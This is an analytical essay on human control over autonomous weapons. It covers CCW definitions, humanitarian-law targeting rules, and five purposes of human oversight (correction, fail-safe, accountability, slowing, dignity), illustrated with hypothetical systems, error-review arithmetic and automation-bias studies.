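# Five purposes of human control over autonomous weapons: correction, fail-safe, accountability, slowing and dignity

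## Autonomous weapons and the people who control them

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage (use force against) targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. An early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. It entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026) points out in a legal study, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that militaries have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning and better sensors are changing that by letting weapons recognise a wider range of targets in busier surroundings.

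Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Much of the discussion concerns keeping "a human" in control, but any attack involves several people. The operator activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it during use. The commander authorises the attack and sets its limits. A legal adviser tells the commander what the law allows. A designer has already decided, perhaps years earlier, what the weapon will treat as a target.

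### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The closest thing to an agreed definition is in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). In it, states describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in any of those tasks. A system still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets, or if it can also be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment. States can still revise the description or exclude certain types of system.

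That wording dates from 18 December 2025 and is not the text of the final report, which the group adopted by consensus in September 2026 and which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. States kept the core of the description but argued over its details until the last evening. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record shortly before the report's adoption how the group understood the amended paragraph. He said that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose for which it was designed or its primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to use such criteria but had not adopted them.

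The other late change, a sentence that states added during 2026, excludes a system from the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair's example was a particular formation they had identified. The description still covers a system if those people have named only a category and the system selects which objects in that category to attack. It therefore excludes a missile that flies to fixed coordinates or homes in on a single radar its crew chose beforehand, but covers a weapon that searches for any tank in a valley.

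Several states thought the exclusion too generous. In an earlier debate, Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates (United Nations, 2026). This objection has force, since a column of trucks that an operator identified as military forty minutes ago may have mixed with civilian traffic since then and still count as a target that a human chose. A campaign group also told Reuters that states had weakened the definition (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states to keep the draft version, which it called "workable and principled".

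Sari's own objection is that the word "select" covers two acts. A human selects a category, such as a type of enemy vehicle, and the machine selects a member of it, so people do part of the selecting even with a fully autonomous weapon. He does not think any deployed weapon could yet run the whole targeting process, from first discovery to final approval. The case commentators cite most often is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small attack drone that forces in Libya reportedly used in March 2020. A UN panel said it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the drone developed and validated its own targets.

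### Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems

Some military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI, as the news outlet Anews noted in an explainer on the Geneva talks. The public often takes "drone" and "autonomous weapon" to mean the same thing, but a person on the ground can still make every decision about whom a remotely piloted drone attacks. The Phalanx, at least in its original form, was an autonomous weapon without AI. It worked from radar tracks and fixed criteria long before modern machine learning.

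Decision-support systems also differ from autonomous weapons in that they are software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. The Pentagon's Project Maven analyses drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a certain address, and then alerts an analyst. Neither system can fire a weapon, and by definition a person must make at least one decision between the software's output and the use of force. Sari concedes, though, that in some cases the person only confirms what the software proposes.

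Three invented systems make these differences concrete.

System A is a hypothetical gun, similar to the real Phalanx, that defends a military base against incoming drones. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer identifies hostile drones and selects which to shoot first, and the gun fires unless the operator at the console stops it.

System B is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case an enemy vehicle. While its radio link holds, an operator can watch what its sensors show and call it off. If the link drops, it continues to search and attack for up to an hour. Its closest real parallel is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars instead of vehicles. The Harpy compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval.

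System C is a program that combines intelligence from many sources into a list of proposed targets. People approve or reject each entry, and a separate weapon carries out the attack.

A and B are autonomous weapons, and C is a decision-support system. A's classification is less obvious than it looks, because an operator sits beside it the whole time. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that weapons like the Phalanx detect targets within parameters that a controller has set, but do not really select them. On the chair's reading of the 2026 text, however, the gun counts as an autonomous weapon because it can do the whole job alone, whether or not somebody is watching.

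### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all three systems. Its duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, and states wrote into the rolling text that machines do not bear them. Three of the law's rules matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

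The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule contains no formula or ratio, so someone has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, though the two are unlike, using what they know before the attack.

Precautions in attack are the steps that attackers are required to take to protect civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

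The duty to verify is difficult to apply to system B. Sari divides it into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular object is about to be hit. A commander can do much of this before launch, but not the last task, because nobody knows then which vehicle the munition will find. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation, until the munition has identified an actual vehicle. He reads the ICRC as holding that the operator must fulfil the duty completely before launch. If Sari is right that verification cannot be complete at launch, the proportionality assessment cannot be either, because it presupposes a verified target.

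### One attack, step by step

Under NATO's procedure, many people normally work on a target before an attack. When an attack is planned well in advance, staff build a file on each candidate and check the intelligence behind it. They then check whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it fits the rules of engagement. Candidates that pass go onto a target list, in some cases a restricted one; others go onto a no-strike list. After an assessment of proportionality, approved targets go onto a prioritised list for the units that will attack them, and those units must still positively identify each target before firing. For fleeting targets, staff follow a much faster version of this process. In its simplest form, an attack has six steps: find, identify, select, authorise, engage and assess.

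Suppose a commander wants to use munition B against enemy armour that is moving through a valley.

Finding means detecting that something is there. Intelligence staff have found signs of armour in the valley, and later the munition's camera will detect individual objects on the ground. The designer chose that camera and set how faint a shape it will register.

The munition identifies the object by comparing its shape with stored profiles of enemy vehicles. The designer has the most influence at this step, because the designer decided which images to train the software on and how close a match must be. If there is video, an operator watching it can disagree with the result.

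Selecting a target means choosing one object over others. The commander has chosen the category, armoured vehicles, and the munition selects the particular vehicle. If it detects three, the designer's rule determines which one it attacks.

The commander authorises force, which means giving permission for it and setting limits on the area, duration, kinds of target and number of attacks. The legal adviser asks whether every vehicle that fits the profile would be a lawful target and who else uses the road at that hour. The adviser can recommend a smaller area or a shorter search, but does not command.

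To engage is to attack. The operator launched the munition and can call it off while the link holds. After that, no one can.

To assess a strike, staff find out whether the munition destroyed the vehicle, whether it was the right vehicle, and who else was hurt. They use other aircraft or reports from the ground, since a munition that has lost its link sends back no pictures. If civilians have died, the legal adviser gives advice on an investigation, and the designer may have to explain why the software found a match.

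In an attack by a remotely piloted drone, the steps come more or less in that order, and the commander authorises a strike on a vehicle that someone has already found and identified. With munition B, the commander gives authorisation first, before the munition has found, identified or selected any vehicle, and so authorises a search without knowing what it will find. The table shows who or what carries out each step for the three systems.

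| Step | A: base-defence gun | B: loitering munition | C: target-listing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar detects objects in the air | Camera detects objects on the ground | Program searches intelligence data |
| Identify | Computer matches the track to a drone profile | Software matches the shape to a vehicle profile | Program proposes an identity and analysts check it |
| Select | Computer ranks the incoming drones | Software picks a matching vehicle | Program ranks candidates and people choose |
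| Authorise | Commander, on ordering the gun into automatic mode | Commander, before launch | Commander, target by target |
| Engage | Gun fires unless the operator stops it | Munition attacks; operator can call it off only while the link holds | The crew of a separate weapon attacks |
| Assess | Operator, from radar and observation | Staff, with other sensors | Analysts and commander |

### In, on and out of the loop

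Military writers often classify weapons by the human's position relative to the "loop", the machine's repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs a person's approval for each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act without approval, but a person supervises it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, no one can intervene after activation.

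System C has a human in the loop when it attacks a target, and system A has a human on the loop. System B's operator is on the loop until the radio link drops in flight, and out of the loop from then on. The labels therefore describe a weapon at a given moment, and a weapon's label may change over time or when someone turns a switch.

The labels also don't specify how much time or information the person has. A person in the loop might have a day to study a target or ten seconds, and might see the raw video or only a name and a score. Nothing in the labels indicates whether the operator at gun A could react before the drone arrived. Someone who calls for "a human in the loop" is therefore asking for a person's approval without setting any standard for its quality.

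### Meaningful human control

That gap gave rise to the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, traced the demand for such control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Moyes was then Article 36's managing partner, so this is close to a first-hand account.

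The paper acknowledged that the word "meaningful" served mainly to mark something that states had yet to define. Advocates of "meaningful human control" had left its content open so that governments could support the phrase. The paper proposed some elements of it: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and someone to hold accountable. It also called for control to be built in before, during and after the use of a weapon.

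Those who accepted the phrase never agreed on what it meant. Article 36 asked for human control "over individual attacks". According to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control over force* (2018), Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted it "over the critical functions" of a weapon, meaning selecting and attacking targets. At the 2026 session Bangladesh argued that a human should determine the specific targets, not just their category, which would rule out munition B as it stands. Turkey stated for the record that references to human control do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes, as a United Nations transcript of a later meeting shows.

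Some of this is ordinary bargaining by states that have such weapons or want them. But people who sincerely want a human in control also have different reasons for it: to correct the machine's errors, to stop it when it fails, to answer for the result, to slow things down, or to respect the dignity of the people it targets.

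## Five purposes of human control and what each demands

The five purposes can be put together from three published lists of what a human should contribute to a machine's decisions, two about weapons and one about algorithms in general. The lists overlap a good deal, but they divide the subject differently and sometimes use the same words for different things.

### Three lists

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguished three roles that people play in today's semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. Without the essential operator, the weapon cannot complete an attack accurately. The moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. The fail-safe can alter or halt the weapon's operation if the weapon begins to fail, or if changed circumstances make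 the attack inappropriate.

His example comes from the air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130 towards coordinates from the air operations centre. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed an unmistakable Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

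Scharre sees all three roles in this episode. The weapon could not fly without the officer, who judged the attack wrong and could still turn it away. The sensor, link and steering all worked, and the weapon was heading where its crew had sent it, so this report calls the officer's last-second turn a correction. Scharre's "fail-safe" covers both correction and stopping a faulty weapon, but the two require different knowledge. The officer had to recognise a church, while an operator who stops a malfunctioning gun has to recognise that the gun is behaving abnormally, and may be able to do so without knowing what it is shooting at.

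In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini took three common arguments against autonomous weapons and asked what a human would have to do to meet each one. The first argument is that these weapons cannot comply with international humanitarian law, partly because machine-learning systems make strange mistakes that a person would easily notice. Human control must therefore be a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from ending in an attack on civilians or in excessive harm. The second is that a weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, with nobody criminally responsible. Human control must then be a "catalyst for accountability", securing the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. The third argument concerns dignity, from which they conclude that a moral agent, not an artificial one, must take decisions affecting the life, body and property of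 people in a war, including combatants.

Both lists include "moral agent", but with different meanings. Scharre wants a moral agent because somebody has to weigh military gain against civilian harm, and he doubts that machines can consider the broader context. Once a weapon selects its own targets, a human who does that weighing during the attack is checking the machine's choice, so this role falls under correction. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a moral agent for the sake of the people under attack, so their demand would still apply even if a machine could do the weighing perfectly.

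In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identified nine reasons why a rule-maker might want a human involved in an algorithm's decisions, with examples from medicine, welfare and criminal sentencing as well as war. Theirs is the longest list, and five of the nine reasons match the purposes discussed here.

In their corrective role, humans address three kinds of error. The algorithm may be factually wrong, as when munition B takes a tractor for a tank. Its output may be right in general but wrong in the case at hand, as when the vehicle is a tank but its crew are climbing out to surrender. Or the output may fit the data but reflect an unjust pattern in them, which is a more likely problem for program C than for a gun that shoots at drones. In the resilience role, a human takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot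 puts the aircraft into a dive. The dignitary role protects the people whom the decision affects, and the accountability role ensures that someone is liable or answerable. In the friction role, a human's slowness is an advantage. A regulator could, for example, slow high-speed share trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

| Purpose | Scharre | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Crootof and colleagues |
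|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fail-safe, where circumstances change; moral agent, in part | Fail-safe, in part | Corrective |
| Fail-safe | Fail-safe, where the weapon fails | Fail-safe | Resilience |
| Accountability | None | Catalyst for accountability | Accountability |
| Slowing | None | None | Friction |
| Dignity | Moral agent, in part | Moral agent | Dignitary |
| Outside the five | Essential operator | None | Justificatory, interface, warm body, stand-in |

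The essential operator is not one of the five purposes because that role exists only where a system technically needs a human to operate it, and an autonomous weapon by definition does not. Slowing appears only in the list that is not specifically about weapons.

The line between correction and fail-safe is not sharp. If gun A mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile drone, the operator should cancel that engagement, which is a correction. If it makes the same mistake ten minutes later, the operator should probably switch it off, which is a fail-safe. The number five is not final either. Crootof and colleagues describe their nine roles as illustrative and stress that one person often fills several at once.

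### The four roles left out

A human in a justificatory role gives reasons for a decision. People who lose a job or receive a prison sentence want to know why, so that they can accept the decision or contest it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Someone a weapon is about to attack has no chance to contest the decision. Reasons matter to investigators and courts afterwards, but giving them at that stage is part of accountability.

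A person in the interface role carries information between a system and its users, as a tax adviser does when typing a client's figures into a program. A soldier who reads program C's coordinates to a gun crew does much the same and may have no influence on the attack.

A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job. Crootof and colleagues mention fighter pilots who resist the idea that drones can replace them. Saving jobs may be a good aim, but it benefits the employee and may leave the people on whom the system acts worse off. They also warn that professions tend to present this motive as correction, because catching the machine's mistakes is easier to defend in public than protecting their own jobs.

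The stand-in is a human who is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Such a person may also be useful in another role, or may be only a formality. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, but they give no count.

The stand-in is the standard case of nominal control. An error-corrector who never catches an error has failed, and so has a fail-safe who cannot reach the switch. A stand-in can't fail in this way because they only have to be present. The same is true of the warm body and, more or less, of someone kept on to take the blame, but of the three, only the stand-in is there to reassure people that the weapon is under control. Any rule that requires "a human" without saying what that person must be able to do can therefore be satisfied with a stand-in.

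An extreme case is a person who presses a fire button whenever a machine prompts them. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses a version from earlier writers in which the person presses the button whenever a light comes on. This person is fully in the loop, since nothing happens unless they press the button. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on AI systems in general, would call this person a "gate" because the process cannot continue without them. A "switch", by contrast, is someone outside the process who can step in but isn't needed for it to continue. In their view, a person who approves everything without real judgement is a gate but not an overseer, and a well-prepared switch may give better protection.

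### Why the purpose should be stated

Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what the human is for. They argue that without a stated purpose, nobody can work out which powers and information that person needs, or tell whether adding the person has helped.

A case they report from Michigan best illustrates the second half of the argument. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent them questionnaires that often went unread, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But if we know that the reviewers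 were there to correct errors, we can conclude that they probably helped and still let far too many errors through. If the agency had wanted reviewers only to slow the program down, we could learn almost nothing about their success from those percentages.

The authors compare three roles for the human. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. A person kept only to absorb liability may need neither that understanding nor that power.

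Three analysts at program C could each click "approve" on the targets it proposes, but for different purposes. The first is there to correct errors, so she needs the images and intercepts behind each entry, and her rejection of a target must stop the attack. The second is there to explain the choices to a superior, so he needs to see why the program proposed each target. The third is there so that the army has someone to blame, and he needs only to be able to log in. A visitor who watched them for a day might see no difference between them, and all three would satisfy a rule requiring human approval of every target.

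The comparison works less well for the second analyst. If he discovers that the program proposed a target for a bad reason but he cannot remove the target, he must either defend an attack he thinks is wrong or keep quiet. Letting him understand a decision but not change it may be enough for producing explanations, but it is a poor arrangement when the decision is to use lethal force. Still, what the human needs depends on the purpose of having a human involved.

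Advocates of "meaningful human control" used that phrase to leave the purpose of control vague, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call "constructive ambiguity". Diplomats have good reason to do this early in a negotiation, because a treaty text that named dignity as a purpose would lose the support of governments that accept only correction. A ministry writing a specification for a console has much less reason to be vague, because the designer has to decide what to put on the screen.

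A stated purpose can also be false. Crootof and colleagues expect few designers to admit that they want somebody to absorb liability. They suggest that regulators require companies to declare what purpose their humans serve, scrutinize them less if they defend their answer well, and fine them if they refuse to answer or answer inaccurately. Militaries have no outside regulator of that kind, so pressure to declare the purpose accurately would have to come from legal reviews, parliaments or other states.

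### What each purpose requires

The table below applies the argument to the five purposes. Its entries are minimum conditions for an autonomous weapon.

| Purpose | What the human must know | Time needed | Authority needed | Must the human act during the attack? | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | What the target really is and who is near it, from more than the machine's own verdict | Enough to check the target and change the decision before impact | To cancel or redirect a single engagement | Yes, or just before it | The weapon hits a wrong target that a competent check would have caught |
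| Fail-safe | How the weapon normally behaves, and that it has stopped behaving that way | Enough to stop it before the harm spreads | To shut down the weapon without asking anyone | Only if something goes wrong | The weapon goes on attacking after it has visibly malfunctioned |
| Accountability | Beforehand, what the weapon is likely to do and where it is unreliable; afterwards, what happened | Enough to consider the decision to use it, then enough to investigate | To refuse or restrict the weapon's use | No | Nobody answers for the harm, or someone does who could not have prevented it |
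| Slowing | That a decision is waiting, and what would follow from it | Longer than the machine needs, by design | To hold up the attack until satisfied | Yes, before force begins or widens | Approval becomes so quick or routine that it delays nothing |
| Dignity | That the target is a person or contains people, and what their situation is | Enough to make a real decision about them | To spare them, even if attacking them would be lawful | Disputed | The weapon attacks someone without any human having decided on force against them |

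Of the five purposes, correction demands the most information. Someone who sees only the machine's label for a target can do little except agree with it. Correction also suffers most from haste, as the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* points out. Oversight catches fewer mistakes in a crisis, when people have to decide quickly on incomplete information, than in traffic management or routine policing, where errors are visible and people can revisit a decision.

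Human control as a fail-safe requires less information about the target but more authority over the weapon. An operator who must phone a superior for permission to shut down a runaway gun cannot serve as a fail-safe, however well trained.

Accountability is the only purpose that clearly does not require anyone to act during the attack. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a human responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. For an autonomous weapon, the final human decision may be the one to launch it.

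Slowing requires a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, meaning that the weapon cannot act without a person's consent. A supervisor who can only interrupt the weapon does not slow anything down by watching. For a fail-safe, though, a switch that interrupts the weapon is enough.

The entry under dignity is "disputed" because there is disagreement over whether people are owed a human decision for its own sake or for what the human can do for them, such as noticing their particular circumstances. On the first view, a decision before launch might be enough if it concerned those people specifically. On the second, someone probably has to look at them shortly before the attack.

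Munition B shows why it helps to keep the rows separate. Its operator can serve both correction and fail-safe while the radio link holds, but nobody can serve either once it drops. Accountability may still be intact then, provided that the commander knew before launch how the munition would behave without a link and was free not to launch it. Gun A's operator may have no time to check each incoming drone but can turn the gun off if it goes wrong. Slowing the gun down could let a drone through. Dignity hardly arises because, as Crootof and colleagues remark of missile defence, an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision.

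### Purposes and general conditions

Many writers have instead looked for one set of conditions that would make control meaningful whatever it was for. Horowitz and Scharre's version has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
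3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre reached these by examining how people already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers. At least thirty countries have defensive systems similar to gun A, whose operators do not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition that condemned such familiar weapons would win little support and would miss whatever is new about autonomy. They applied this criticism to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that in 2014 demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly suspending any attack. They replied that commanders have lacked such awareness at least since the catapult, and that even a thrown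 rock cannot be called back.

They did consider purposes, beginning with three concerns that they thought any definition had to address: accountability, moral responsibility and controllability. But they then merged these into a single test, which a weapon can pass even if human control fails to serve some of the five purposes. They hold that operators have effective control even over weapons that nobody can recall after launch, so long as the operators understand how the weapon will behave. By that standard, munition B can pass after its link has dropped. This seems right for accountability but not for correction, since nobody can now correct the munition's mistake if a family's lorry has just driven into the search area. Slowing plays no part in the test.

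Their best reply would be that no weapon has ever served every purpose at every moment, and that requiring this would outlaw even weapons as old as the sling. That is true, but one can state the purposes without insisting on all of them. An army could announce that its operators cannot correct B once the link is lost, and that it will compensate by limiting B's search to ten minutes or to an area without civilians. Other states could then argue about whether those limits are enough. A certificate of meaningful control would not show them what the army had given up.

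Horowitz and Scharre also describe a split over what "meaningful human control" is meant to add to the law. Some people see it as a way to make sure that weapons comply with existing law. Others see it as a further requirement, and think a weapon without it should be illegal even if it complied with every other rule. The five purposes help explain the split. The case for correction weakens if machines come to make fewer mistakes than the people checking them, so it fits the first view. The argument from dignity, at least in Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, doesn't depend on how well the machine performs and needs something like the second view.

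### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green objects to requiring human oversight at all. He argues that such requirements often legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their basic problems. According to Crootof and colleagues, who cite the article, his objection applies whatever role the human is supposed to play, so stating a purpose for the oversight does not avoid it.

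Naming a purpose for human control could even make matters worse. Suppose an army runs program C on poor data and critics complain. The ministry answers that a trained analyst, whose stated purpose is correction, checks every proposed target. This sounds much better than "there is a human in the loop". But if the analyst has ten seconds per target and sees only a name and a score, the program is as dangerous as before and harder to criticise.

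Green was writing about government algorithms in general, and his argument doesn't show how often this happens with weapons. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of decision, and armies have at least as much reason as welfare agencies to want public approval for their software.

A stated purpose should therefore carry no weight until someone has shown that the human can fulfil it. The ministry could set a failure threshold in advance, plant known errors in the target list, and count how many the analyst removes under normal working conditions. If no person could meet the requirements in the time available, adding one would not solve the problem. Crootof and colleagues note that demanding a better algorithm can also address a worry about errors, and they want regulators to look at the whole system instead of just the human in it. Green would move the burden of oversight from individuals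 to institutions. For munition B, that might mean that the ministry had to justify using it at all without a working link before anyone discussed who should sit at the console.

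## Correcting the machine's targeting errors

The philosopher Davidovic (2022) observes in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that people who want a human in the loop mostly want one for safety. A machine will sometimes pick the wrong target, and a person might notice in time to correct it. Correction is probably the easiest of the five purposes to test, because researchers can measure how often people notice these errors, at least in experiments.

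### Three kinds of error

Crootof, Kaminski and Price's three kinds of correction are easiest to tell apart with program C.

The first kind of error is factual. For example, the program lists a man as a fighter because a phone registered in his name keeps calling a known commander, but he sold the phone last year. An analyst can correct this with a single fact if it comes from outside the program's data.

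Sometimes the program is right in general but wrong for the situation. It may correctly list a house as a command post, but if three families fleeing the fighting moved into the ground floor this morning, an attack that would have been lawful yesterday may now cause excessive civilian harm. Crootof and colleagues give a medical parallel in which a program's estimate of a treatment's risk may be based on the assumption that doctors can give blood, which is false for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it. They also warn against overdoing such adjustments, because a reviewer who treats every case as special gives up the consistency that algorithms offer.

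Bias is harder to see. Suppose an army has watched one district far more closely than the others for years. Its residents appear in more intercepts, so the program gives them higher scores for the same conduct. Each entry is based on real calls and meetings, so an analyst who reads one entry at a time will find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, someone has to compare many entries from different districts with what staff later learned about the people listed.

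### From proposal to decision

Correction follows the same steps in all three cases, and each step can fail. The machine proposes a target, and a human checks the proposal against independent information, then accepts, changes or rejects it.

The analyst can only review what the program shows. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias from what it calls the "triage trap". In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has narrowed the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Software can also filter out evidence in this way. If the program leaves out a note that a building houses a clinic, the analyst has no reason to look for it.

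Well-meant changes to the display can have this effect too. Davidovic imagines a system that identifies legitimate targets better than people do. During tests, staff keep distrusting it when a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The designers remove the misleading detail from the display, and staff then correctly agree with the machine more often. But if the object later really is a school bus, the operator may not see it.

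The comparison is unreliable if the second source isn't independent. For example, the writer of a drone report that appears to confirm an entry may have read that entry first. People also compare less well when they are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on spotting undersea threats in which fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms.

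Finally, the analyst may doubt a target but approve it anyway, because rejecting it requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click. Changing an entry is also risky, because if she corrects a target's address, she has in effect proposed a new target. Somebody else should check it.

### The arithmetic of a review

Four numbers describe what a review achieves. N is the number of proposals and e is the share of them that are wrong. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects a share v of the valid ones. Then:

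- wrong strikes left = N × e × (1 − d)
- valid targets lost = N × (1 − e) × v

Suppose program C proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If the analysts catch 30% of the wrong targets, 70 remain. If they also reject 5% of the 900 valid targets, the army loses 45 of those. It then carries out 925 strikes, and 7.6% of them hit the wrong target, compared with 10% without review.

The table shows how the result changes with other invented values, always for 1,000 proposals.

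| Situation | e | d | v | Wrong strikes left | Valid targets lost | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| The example above | 10% | 30% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
| Better evidence for the analysts | 10% | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Same evidence, stricter analysts | 10% | 60% | 15% | 40 | 135 | 5.0% |
| Analysts who reject at random | 10% | 5% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 10% |
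| Accurate program, trusting analysts | 2% | 10% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 1.9% |

An army can reduce wrong strikes by telling its analysts to reject any doubtful target, but they then tend to reject more valid targets too. Better evidence can help them reject more of the machine's wrong targets without rejecting more valid ones.

The number of proposals matters as much as the quality of the review. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) uses illustrative figures to contrast a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with software that generates fifty a day. At fifty a day, program C would make a thousand proposals in twenty days, and 70 wrong strikes would remain after review. A human process that proposed a hundred targets a year and got three in ten wrong would produce 30 wrong strikes in that year.

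In a real war nobody knows e or d with any confidence, because that would require finding out afterwards who each target really was. An army can estimate d by planting known errors in the list, but it can learn e only from investigations.

### A reviewer with only the machine's data

Suppose the analyst sees only a name and a score. She may still reject some entries, from caution or on a hunch, but she cannot tell the wrong ones from the valid ones. She therefore rejects both at the same rate, so d equals v. If that rate is 5%, she prevents 5 wrong strikes and loses 45 valid targets. The review reduces the number of strikes, but 10% of those that remain are still wrong.

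The analyst is better off if she can see the raw data behind the score, but with the same data as the program, she can catch only its misreadings, not errors in the data itself. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong entries come from bad data, such as the phone still registered to its former owner, and 40 from the program misreading good data. If she catches half of those 40, d is 20%, and it can't exceed 40% even if she catches them all.

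Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a humanlike robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

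When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed. Participants who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept it. The researchers designed the task to create a sense of grave decisions under uncertainty, not to model real military targeting. It does show how people respond when they can no longer see the image and must weigh a fading memory against the machine's answer.

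### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the advice is reliable. In the arithmetic above, automation bias lowers d and algorithm aversion raises v.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was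 right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge of AI leading people to trust it too much. But they measured switching, which is not a mistake when the new answer is correct. During practice, participants had identified on average only 2.65 of five aircraft, barely more than they would have by guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

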